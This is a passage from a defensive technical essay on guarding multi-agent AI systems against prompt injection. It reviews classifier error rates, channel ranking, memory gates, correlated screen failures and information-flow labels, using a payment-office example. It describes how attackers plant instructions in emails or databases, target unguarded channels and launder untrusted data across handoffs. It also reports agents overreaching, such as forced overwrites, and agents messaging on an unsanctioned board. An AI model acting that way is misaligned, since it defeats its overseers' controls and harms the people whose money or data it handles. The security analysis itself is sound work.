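Anthropic explains why each check exists but not why the outbound check can refuse while the return check can only warn. The reason is probably timing. When the outbound check runs, the subagent hasn't done anything, so a refusal wastes little work. When the return check runs, the subagent has finished, and discarding its report would waste that work without undoing any of its actions. The classifier has also checked each of those actions, and it will check the orchestrator's next actions too. But a warning works only if the orchestrator heeds it, and the orchestrator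 is about to read the text that may have compromised the subagent.

### Auto mode's error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. The second reasons at length, but only about actions that the first stage has flagged. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured false negatives on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 invented attempts to send private data out:

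| | False positives, ordinary use | False negatives, real overreach | False negatives, invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it can reduce false positives but can't catch dangerous actions that the first missed. It cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000. It also releases some dangerous actions, which raises the share of real overreach that gets through to about one in six.

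The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. It corresponds to about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases involve an honest agent that did too much, for instance by deleting something it thought was in the way, so they provide little evidence about prompt injection. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for the probe or for the checks at handoffs.

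In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took that as permission for a forced overwrite, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A classifier in the payment office would be prone to the same mistake, because the manager's request to pay the invoices that are due sounds like permission to pay whatever invoice Message A describes.

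When the system blocks an action, the agent continues the job. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks a person, or shuts down if nobody is available. A false positive therefore usually means that the agent has to try again once.

### Ranking the channels

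Auto mode has one orchestrator and its subagents, so the handoffs are easy to list. A larger system may have dozens of channels, each carrying messages from one agent to another. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to decide which channels to guard first without using attack data.

Their method scores each channel in three steps:

1. Measure the channel's position in the network. Three measures raise its score: how many of the shortest routes between agents use it, how long the detour would be without it, and whether any detour exists. Three others lower the score, because they count the other connections that the sender and receiver have.
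2. Run harmless tasks with the channel removed, then again with its messages replaced by empty filler, and record how far accuracy falls each time.
3. Turn each measure into a rank between 0 and 1 among the system's channels, reverse the three that lower the risk, and take the average.

For a channel $e$, with $F$ as the set of eight measures and $\tilde{r}_f(e)$ as the channel's rank on measure $f$ after any reversal, the score is

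$$\text{MESA}(e) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \tilde{r}_f(e)$$

The weights are equal because weights fitted to attack data did no better on arrangements left out of the fitting. In the payment office, the channel from the analyst to the orchestrator would probably score high, because the orchestrator would have no information about which invoices matched an order if the analyst's messages contained only filler.

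Li and colleagues tested the ranking by attacking the channels one at a time. In each attack, a language model rewrote the channel's messages to be relevant but false. The attack succeeded if the system then failed a task it had previously got right. These attacks resemble Message B more than Message A. In the main tests, a customer-service team with five roles, such as a database agent and a supervisor, decided 20 invented cases about refunds and warranties.

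The success of an attack depended heavily on how the agents were connected. In customer service, an attack on a single channel succeeded about 35% of the time on average when five agents formed a chain, and about 10% when all five could write to each other (a mesh). An agent in a chain hears from only one other agent, so it can't check a false message against another source, while an agent in a mesh may receive the correct information from someone else. Success also depended on the task. When identical agents debated a question they could all read, attacks succeeded only 7% of the time on average, even in the worst arrangement.

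Within one arrangement, a few channels accounted for most of the damage. In customer service, the most vulnerable 20% of channels produced 59% of the successful attacks. Identifying them in advance is harder, and these are the shares of successful attacks that began on the channels each method chose:

| Method of choosing | 10% of channels | 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
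| Network position only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |

Choosing channels with full knowledge of the attack results would have covered 39.6% at the 10% budget, so MESA came fairly close. Random choice covers more than 10% because the budget rounds up to a whole channel, and one channel in a five-agent chain is a quarter of the channels. Almost all of the improvement came from the harmless test runs. Choosing from a diagram of who can write to whom was barely better than chance, so a company that wants to place its screens well should probably try switching each channel off.

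The ranking helps only where agents hold different information. On a software task where every agent had the same specification, MESA beat random choice by 1.2 percentage points. The payment office is closer to the customer-service team, because only the reader opens the emails. The ranking tests also used only three small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger models might resist false messages better or fail on different channels.

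### A real detector and an informed attacker

A check can cover a channel without stopping the attacks on it, so Li and colleagues installed a detector that compares the claims in a message with evidence the receiver has from other sources. It replaces a suspicious message with a neutral placeholder, and the agents redo the rest of the task.

| Channels screened | Attacks prevented | Score on harmless tasks | Calls to the detector |
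|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that guarding a fifth of the channels prevented almost as many attacks as guarding all of them, with far fewer calls and less harm to ordinary work. That result is useful, but the uncertainty is large: the 95% interval runs from 21% to 44% for MESA and from almost nothing to 29% for random choice. The last row also shows that about two-thirds of the attacks succeeded even with a detector on every channel, which better placement can't fix. The detector also flagged about 14% of harmless messages, which would create a lot of extra work for the payment office.

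A ranking of channels can help the attacker as well as the defender. Li and colleagues let an attacker corrupt three channels while the defender guarded two. An attacker who knew the ranking but not which channels were guarded attacked the top three, two of which were guarded, and succeeded between 7% and 20% of the time. An attacker who knew both used the next three on the list and succeeded up to 97% of the time. Given how little the real detector stopped, the low figures probably depend on the assumption that a guard blocks everything on its channel.

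Their remedy is to choose the guarded channels at random before each run, from among those near the top of the ranking. They tested this on the three arrangements with the fewest alternative routes. The attacker knew the method of choosing but not the result:

| Which two channels the defender guards | Attacker knows only the ranking | Attacker knows the defender's method |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
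| Two at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two at random from all | 14.7% | 55.0% |

Randomising did slightly worse against the less informed attacker and about ten points better against the better informed one, who still succeeded nearly half the time. Guarding only two channels leaves a determined attacker plenty of others to use. A company should at least keep its ranking secret, but secrecy is weak protection.

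In these tests, the attacker could rewrite messages on any channel, which a supplier sending emails can't do. Li and colleagues also sorted the channels by how hard they are to reach. Messages from internal agents, such as the supervisor, did the most damage. About 70% of these attacks succeeded in a ring of five agents, but an attacker would first have to compromise one of those agents or intercept its messages. Attacks on the easier channels succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. Reports from the database agent were more dangerous than messages from the agent that talked to customers, because the other agents treated database reports as fact and were more suspicious of customers' statements. In the payment office, the other agents might trust the reader's reports if they read like records, or be more suspicious if they read like something a supplier has said.

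When the attacker could use only reachable channels and the defender guarded the one MESA ranked highest, attack success fell from 16.3% to 10.4% with a central hub and from 5% to 3% in a chain, but didn't change in a ring or a mesh. So MESA's ranking may add little to a good check on emails if the attacker can only send emails.

### Gates on shared memory

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, study attacks that wait in memory. Each agent in their systems has private notes, and some notes move into a store that all the agents can read. MAPLE-Guard puts a gate at each of four points:

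- The write gate can reject a new entry, store it as inactive, add a notice that nobody has verified it, or accept it.
- The retrieval gate runs when an agent looks something up, and removes risky entries before they reach the agent's prompt.
- The promotion gate decides whether a private note may enter the shared store.
- The reuse gate checks that an entry is still active and that the agent asking for it has permission to use it.

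The first three gates use a risk score between 0 and 1, which code calculates from eight signals without calling a language model. The entry's origin and its movement between agents account for 44% of the weight. Other signals include claims that the entry is "verified" and instructions to reuse it. The retrieval gate blocks an entry at a score of 0.48. The promotion gate is stricter, blocking at 0.34, because a shared note can affect every agent. It also blocks any entry with an external-source label, whatever the wording. If Message B were labeled accurately, this rule would keep its account number out of the shared store, but it would also keep out genuine new numbers.

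Xiong and colleagues tested teams of eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker, for three rounds per task, and they report two measures. Multi-agent defence success is the share of tasks in which at least half of the honest agents (or a strict majority, depending on the benchmark) answered correctly in the last round. Retrieval damage is the share of all the honest agents' last answers in which the agent had retrieved a poisoned entry and then failed the task. The two needn't add up to 100%, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of answers. Neither measures whether the attacker got the result it wanted.

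The most informative test compared all four gates with a version that had only the retrieval gate, using the same risk score and the same information. The task was to choose the right action in a simulated set of apps. The agents ran on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the figures are averages over four arrangements of agents:

| Version | Defence success | Retrieval damage |
|---|---|---|
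| All four gates | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval gate only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four gates, no feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

The first two rows are good evidence for checking memory before anyone reads it. In a separate test on long conversation histories, removing the promotion gate did more harm than removing any other gate. Without it, defence success fell from 73.6% to 60.0%, and retrieval damage rose from 0.9% to 14.5%.

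The third row suggests that a company should expect less than the full version's results. After each task, the full version uses an answer key to check whether the agents were right, and adjusts its trust in the entries they used. Without that feedback, four gates did only slightly better than one gate that had it. A payment office has no answer key. It might learn of a wrong payment weeks later, when the real supplier complains, and until then the false account number would seem to have worked.

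The guard also assumes that the records of who wrote each entry are genuine. Xiong and colleagues didn't test an attacker who forges them, and they accept that someone could write entries that stay below each threshold. They also tested PIGuard, a detector that only scans retrieved entries for injected instructions. On one of their five benchmarks, which tests attacks through tools, PIGuard's defence success with the Gemma model was 60.5%, compared with 33.3% for MAPLE-Guard. The two defences seem to catch different attacks, since on long conversation histories PIGuard alone reached 55.4%, MAPLE-Guard alone 42.3%, and the two together 69.6%.

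### Channels that nobody listed

All of these designs start from a list of places where content can pass. MESA needs declared channels that stay the same long enough to test, and Li and colleagues say that temporary or improvised routes would require a different approach. MAPLE-Guard covers only entries that go through its memory manager. If the reader and the payer can both open the same spreadsheet, one can leave a note there for the other, and screening their messages won't catch it.

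METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Checking the final action has an advantage over screening messages in such cases, because code that compares the account number on a payment with the one on file works the same way whether the number arrived in a report, a spreadsheet or a message on a board that nobody knew about.

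## Does a screen at every handoff add up?

A company that can't tell which handoffs matter most might screen all of them. If each screen misses one malicious message in six, two in a row should miss only one in 36, provided the screens make their mistakes independently. But false alarms also build up with every screen.

### False alarms over a whole job

Suppose a screen wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless messages, and the agents pass $n$ messages to each other during a job with no attack under way. If an alarm on one message doesn't affect the chance of an alarm on another, the chance of finishing without any is

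$$P(\text{no false alarm}) = (1-f)^n$$

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy put a small classifier at every agent's boundary in a system of six agents that analyse financial documents. Its false-positive rate was 2.3%, and their example job has 15 messages. Auto mode's classifier had a rate of 0.4%, though on tool calls rather than messages. The formula gives these shares of harmless jobs with no false alarm:

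| False-positive rate | 15 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 71% | 10% |
| 0.4% | 94% | 67% |

In practice, false alarms probably cluster. If an oddly formatted invoice number triggers an alarm in the reader's report, it can trigger another when the analyst passes it on. With clustering, fewer jobs have false alarms, but those jobs get several each. The average per job is still $n \times f$, which for 15 messages at 2.3% is about one false alarm every three jobs.

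How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. At the higher false-alarm rate, the company would lose 29% of its harmless 15-message jobs if every alarm ended the job. If the agent can try again, as in Anthropic's auto mode, the same alarms add an average of about 0.35 attempts per job.

Retrying helps only if the agent can change whatever caused the alarm. The reader can reword a clumsy sentence, but it can't change a supplier's genuine new account number. A screen that flags new account numbers will block that report every time until a person steps in. Each retry also gives an attacker another chance to get past the screen.

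The delay is a smaller problem, at least with fast screens. In Paul and Nandy's system, signing a message takes 3 milliseconds and screening it takes 12, so 15 messages add 225 milliseconds to a job that otherwise takes 4.8 seconds, an increase of 4.7%. A screen that has to reason in words would be much slower. At one second per message, it would add 15 seconds to the same job if the messages went out one after another.

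### Two screens, one blind spot

If two screens each miss a share $m$ of malicious messages, and their misses have a correlation of $r$, the chance that both miss the same message is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the screens always miss the same messages. With $m$ at 17%, auto mode's miss rate on real overreach, the results are:

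| Correlation | Both screens miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% |
| 0.39 | 8.4% |
| 0.6 | 11.4% |
| 0.8 | 14.2% |
| 1 | 17% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second screen catches only about a sixth of what the first one misses. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for screens between agents, but it has been measured for language models that judge other kinds of text.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. On 51 of 1,000 questions all nine models were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar{r}$ among $k$ judges into an equivalent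 number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

For the nine models this is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

The obvious ways to vary a second screen don't seem to solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company. The 60% can't be used as $r$, because a screen gives only two verdicts,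 so two screens that are both wrong always agree. But it does suggest that models often go wrong for the same reasons.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Upgrading both screens may therefore lower $m$ while raising $r$. These studies all used models that are now old, but if the trend has continued, newer models' mistakes will be more alike.

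A screen can also miss an error for the same reason the agent made it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a checker that would catch a share $q$ of an agent's errors if the two had no causes of error in common. If they share the cause of an error with probability $\rho$, the checker catches only $q(1-\rho)$. Suppose the reader gets 10% of its reports wrong, the checker would catch 90% of those without shared causes, and one retry after a catch fails 20% of the time. Without shared causes, 2.8% of reports reach the analyst with an error. If half the errors have a shared cause, the figure rises to 6.4%. The reader and its screen may well be the same model, in which case a sentence that misled the reader is likely to mislead the screen.

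When any screen in a chain can block a message, one correct screen is enough to stop a malicious one, whereas a panel that votes would let it through if most of the models were wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The drawback of the chain is that it also blocks a harmless message if any screen wrongly flags it.

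### Seven layers, measured

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested how well such a chain works against an attacker who knows the defences. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model that is easy to prompt into giving harmful answers. The strongest was a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts and responses. The others included filters on the wording, classifiers applied to the model's internal activations, and an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

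| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |
| The six without the guard model | 57% | 82% |

Adding six weaker layers to the guard model made no measurable difference to how many attacks succeeded, but it roughly tripled the refusals. The team also attacked four pairs of weaker safeguards, and no pair stopped more attacks than its stronger member did alone. Based on separate tests of each layer, 47% of attacks were expected to get past all six weaker layers, but 57% did.

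The harmless prompts were written to resemble the harmful ones, so ordinary messages would probably cause fewer refusals. The tests also used requests for forbidden answers, not messages between agents. The full stack refused 23 of the 100 harmless prompts that no safeguard refused on its own, because some layers change the model's output and other layers then react to the change. This seems relevant to handoffs, because screens that redact or rewrite messages could interfere with each other in a similar way.

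Attacks that got past one safeguard often got past another, even though the safeguards used different methods. Much of this overlap arose because some requests easily got past every weak layer. Controlling for how readily the unprotected model complied removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker layers. Kohli controlled instead for how much people disagreed about each question, which explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. The tasks are very different, but the contrast suggests that a person can't easily tell by looking which messages will cause several models to fail at once.

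### One malicious message in ten thousand

A later screen also has a harder job because an earlier one has already removed most of the attacks. After the mailbox screen in the earlier example, about 9,900 emails a month remain, and one of them is malicious. Suppose the next screen detects 90% of malicious messages and has a false-positive rate of 0.4%. With $p$ as the share of messages that are malicious, $d$ as the detection rate and $f$ as the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

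$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

If one message in 10,000 is malicious, about 2% of the screen's alarms are real. Each month it raises roughly 40 false ones and, in most months, one real alarm.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both but wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms a day. Only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and he expected people to stop paying attention to them. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. A higher detection rate would barely help, because harmless events so outnumber intrusions. Erbacher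 (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that the problem persisted.

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how people handle intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. At 2%, the clerk who handles the payment office's alarms would rightly expect nearly every one to be false, and would probably dismiss the real one too.

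Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some direct evidence on people who review agents' actions. In its study, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

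The testers would have added little as a second screen. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. The result also favours a product that Anthropic sells. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people guarding their own money might do better. They might also do better with fewer and more substantial questions. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

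### What another screen has to add

A further screen is worth having if it catches enough of what the existing screens miss to justify its false alarms. It's more likely to do that if it has different information or fails for different reasons. In the payment office, one malicious email a month gets past the mailbox screen. Suppose the second screen, with its 0.4% false-positive rate, would also miss 10% of malicious emails on its own. Its value then depends on the correlation with the first:

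| Correlation with the mailbox screen | Malicious emails caught per month | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 44 |
| 0.39 | 0.55 | 72 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 220 |

If a clerk spends five minutes on each alarm, the last row comes to about 18 hours of work for every malicious email caught. A company that could lose £50,000 to a single email might still accept that, but it should first look for a check with a lower correlation.

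*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how to find one. In its experiments, agents proposed changes to data systems, such as altering a database, and two checkers, both small language models, had to approve each change. The first checker read a source that could be out of date. The second was either the same model or a different one, and read either the same source or an independent copy.

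When two different models read the shared source, they approved 62.9% of the unsafe changes. One of those models alone approved 63.6%, so adding the other made almost no difference. When the second model read the independent copy, the pair approved 22.9%. Overall, an independent source cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 40.9 percentage points, and a different model cut them by an estimated 11.3.

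Some of that improvement came from rejecting more changes overall, including safe ones. One of the models wrongly rejected 31.4% of safe changes when it read the shared source and 62.8% when it read the independent copy, and its overall accuracy didn't improve. The other model's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 68.7%. The shared faults were stale data that the researchers planted on purpose, not attacks, and a separate source showed no benefit in a second test on questions about financial documents. The study is therefore better evidence that the source matters than of the size of its effect.

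Message B poses the same problem as a stale source. Every screen of the reader's report receives the same false account number, so a third or fourth model has no better basis for detecting the error than the first. Code that compares the number with the company's own list uses information the email's author couldn't supply. Auto mode's probe and action classifier also use different information from each other, so text that gets past the probe can't influence the classifier directly.

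Independent information can still go out of date before the agent acts. In a live test, Zheng and colleagues had another program change the data between the last check and the action, and gates that relied only on checkers failed. A guard that tested every condition inside the same database transaction as the action let nothing unsafe through in 216 runs. In the payment office, the comparison with the supplier list should therefore run as part of sending the payment. If it ran an hour earlier, the manager could freeze the account in the meantime, and the payer would still send the money.

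## How are agents sorted into trust tiers, and what enforces the tiers?

Trust tiers remove the need to judge whether a message is harmful, which screening requires. If a company rules that nothing from outside may decide where its money goes, the rule stops Message A (the open order to pay) and Message B (the false notice of new bank details) whatever their wording, but it also stops a genuine notice of new bank details. How well the rule holds depends on whether it relies on a model to follow it or is enforced by code outside the model.

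### Tiers that a model has to respect

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which some sources have more authority than others. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, gives text in tool outputs and quoted documents no authority by default. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a subagent should treat the orchestrator that gives it work as its operator or user, and the orchestrator should treat whatever the subagent returns as information. In the payment office, the orchestrator should therefore treat the reader's report as a set of claims, even if it repeats Message A word for word.

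Ye and colleagues showed that the style of a text can outweigh the tag that marks its role, so a model can misapply the hierarchy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from companies and universities, calls such hierarchies "probabilistic at best" and argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats a program, and enforce security outside the model.

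Even perfect obedience to the hierarchy wouldn't fully protect a system with several agents. The payer is supposed to do what the orchestrator tells it, so if Message A fools the orchestrator, the payer has no reason under the hierarchy to refuse the resulting order.

### The least trusted source sets the label

Code can instead track where each value came from, using an integrity label that records whether untrusted sources have influenced it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a system for agents that keep information between requests, builds on two ideas from the 1970s.

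Denning (1976) arranged security levels in a lattice. For integrity, this means that any two levels have a highest level that is no more trusted than either. When a value $z$ depends on $x$ and $y$, it gets that level:

$$I(z) = I(x) \sqcap I(y)$$

With only two levels, trusted and untrusted, a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Larger lattices can include levels where neither ranks above the other. For example, warehouse records and legal department records might each be reliable on their own subject, and a value that combined them would drop to a level below both.

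Biba (1977) supplied the rule for using the labels, which is that low-integrity data may not influence high-integrity actions. If action $a$ requires level $R(a)$, it may use $x$ only when

$$R(a) \sqsubseteq I(x)$$

For confidentiality, by contrast, a combined value is as secret as its most secret input, and may go only to people with permission to read it.

This is what happens to Message B in the payment office if the payment tool requires trusted input:

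| Step | Sources of the content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for payment of the invoices that are due | The manager | Trusted |
| The reader opens Message B | An outside sender | Untrusted |
| The reader reports the new account number | Message B | Untrusted |
| The analyst matches an invoice to a purchase order | The reader's report and the company's database | Untrusted |
| The orchestrator tells the payer to use the new account | The manager's request and the analyst's result | Untrusted |
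| The payer calls the payment tool | The orchestrator's instruction | Untrusted, so code refuses the call |

The code refuses the payment at the last step, before any money moves, and doesn't have to detect that the account number is false. Message A fails at the same step, because an order to pay stays untrusted no matter how many agents repeat it.

Every honest invoice fails there too, since they all arrive by email. The company needs a way to pay without using untrusted data. The payer could take the account number from the supplier list and the amount from the purchase order, both of which are the company's own records. The decision to pay must also not depend on the emails, because Girrens and Wang label the decisions in a plan as well as the values. If the agents go through the emailed invoices and make one payment for each, every payment is untrusted, even when its account and amount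 come from company records. The emails have no influence on the payments if the agents instead go through the purchase orders that the warehouse has marked as delivered.

### Keeping the planner away from outside text

An agent that reads everything soon has untrusted text in its context, and under Biba's rule it can then do very little. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models, which he called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives only trusted instructions and decides which actions to take. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its output is stored in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sending a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The privileged model finds the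 notes and sends the summary but reads neither.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this pattern into a working system. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system that builds on it, describes roughly these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
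3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted text, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Message A can't add a payment, because the plan exists before any model opens the email. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one. Message B works within an existing branch by changing the contents of the account-number variable, and the program pays that account as planned. Only a policy at step 5 can stop it, for instance by requiring that the number come from the supplier list. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's protection therefore depends on someone writing a correct policy for each tool.

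*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that lets the planner choose one action at a time. Code keeps a label covering everything in the planner's context. If a tool result would lower that label, FIDES puts the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs information from the result, it can have a quarantined model extract an answer in a fixed format. It can also open the variable, but this makes its context untrusted and rules out later actions that require trust. A policy check compares each proposed action with the labels.

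Some tasks are impossible without opening a variable. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contain. Posting a comment the user dictated is data-independent, but completing everything on a to-do list isn't, because the planner has to know what is on the list before it can choose its tools.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES stopped every attack when it had appropriate policies. Without the policy checks, practical attacks worked against every planner in the comparison, including FIDES, so hiding the text wasn't enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

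### When one agent's output becomes another's instruction

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether giving each agent its own CaMeL protects a team of agents. Their team had an orchestrator, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends emails and Slack messages, all using GPT-5.2. The user asked the team to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

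The attack did not change the plans the first two agents followed, because neither planning model received the database's contents. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the task for the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole task as a trusted request from its user. That model wrote a plan that sent the summary to the colleague and a copy to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data crossed a handoff and arrived as a trusted instruction. They ran the agents without data policies to isolate the problem. A policy in the third agent would probably have missed the attack too, since the attacker's address reached that agent as part of a user's request. In the payment office, the table above gives the right result only if every handoff preserves the labels. If the orchestrator writes the account number into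 an ordinary message, the payer may take it for the manager's choice.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends each task through two channels. The subagent's planning model receives the instruction, while values from untrusted sources travel with their tags in variables the model can't read. The payer's planning model would see the instruction to pay a supplier but not the account number, which would still be tagged as untrusted.

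In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap left by putting CaMeL in each agent therefore matters mainly against an attacker who targets it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

### Limits on tools

A simpler kind of tier gives each agent only the permissions its task requires, following the principle of least privilege. The reader would have access to the mailbox but not to the bank or the supplier list, and the payer would have the payment tool but not the mailbox. A compromised reader could still pass on false information, but it couldn't send money itself.

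A list of permitted tools can fail to protect a system if its designer misjudges what a tool can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a past flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains but let a network-testing command run without asking. An injected instruction could use that command to leak passwords or keys. The result of Lupinacci and colleagues' small follow-up test also depended on what a seemingly limited tool could do.

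*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a programming language to make such limits finer. Agents act by writing programs. Before a program runs, a type checker verifies that each function receives the right kind of value, and rejects the program if it breaks the policy. In one example, an agent may add entries to a bibliography only if they come from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The function that writes an entry accepts only a "trusted" record, and only the function that fetches records from DBLP can create one. The payment office could work the same way, with a payment function that accepts only accounts looked up in the supplier list.

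An agent can't give a subagent looser permissions than its own, so a compromised orchestrator without access to the bank couldn't create a helper that has it. Zhou and colleagues report that their agents completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL did.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, sets tiers by the combination of capabilities an agent has. It covers three capabilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent may have any two in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

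Dividing work among agents satisfies the rule only if something also stops untrusted text from passing between them. In the payment office, only the reader opens untrusted emails and only the payer can pay, so each agent seems to satisfy the rule when checked alone. But if the reader's output reaches the payer, the payer is indirectly processing untrusted input and has all three properties.

### Raising a label

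Under the rules so far, labels can only fall. Endorsement raises the label of data after a check or an approval, so passing a screen can move data to a higher trust tier.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows why endorsement is attractive. Suppose an honest email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring an action that untrusted data is not allowed to trigger. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, a person has to approve each action. If the person endorses the email first, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. But the person then has to judge the whole email at once, before seeing the actions it will lead to, and if they overlook a bad item, they won't be asked about it later.

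A company could let a screen endorse emails, so that every email that passes counts as trusted. With the earlier example's figures of ten malicious emails a month and a 10% false-negative rate, the screen would mark about one malicious email a month as trusted. Biba's rule alone would block a payment based on any of the ten, but it would allow one based on the endorsed email because the account number is now labeled reliable. A tier therefore protects only as well as the weakest check that can raise a label. The 10% is an average over all malicious emails. A screen that looks for instructions would miss nearly every email like Message B, so endorsing whatever it passes would remove almost all of the tier's protection against those emails.

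Girrens and Wang avoid this by never treating a model's processing as a check. When their quarantined model summarizes an untrusted email, the summary is also untrusted, however harmless it looks. MAPLE-Guard's promotion gate is close to endorsement because other agents rely on whatever it admits to the shared memory, so it needs the same caution.

A narrower endorsement does less harm when it is wrong. Girrens and Wang suggest separate labels for each field, different requirements for each argument of a tool, and endorsements with a limited scope. In the payment office, a clerk could phone the supplier on the number already on file, and code could then endorse only that account number for that supplier. The rest of the email would stay untrusted. FIDES can also use the type of an extracted answer when deciding whether to endorse it, since an attacker can do little with an answer limited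 to a short fixed list, though narrow formats have their own weaknesses.

### What strict labels cost

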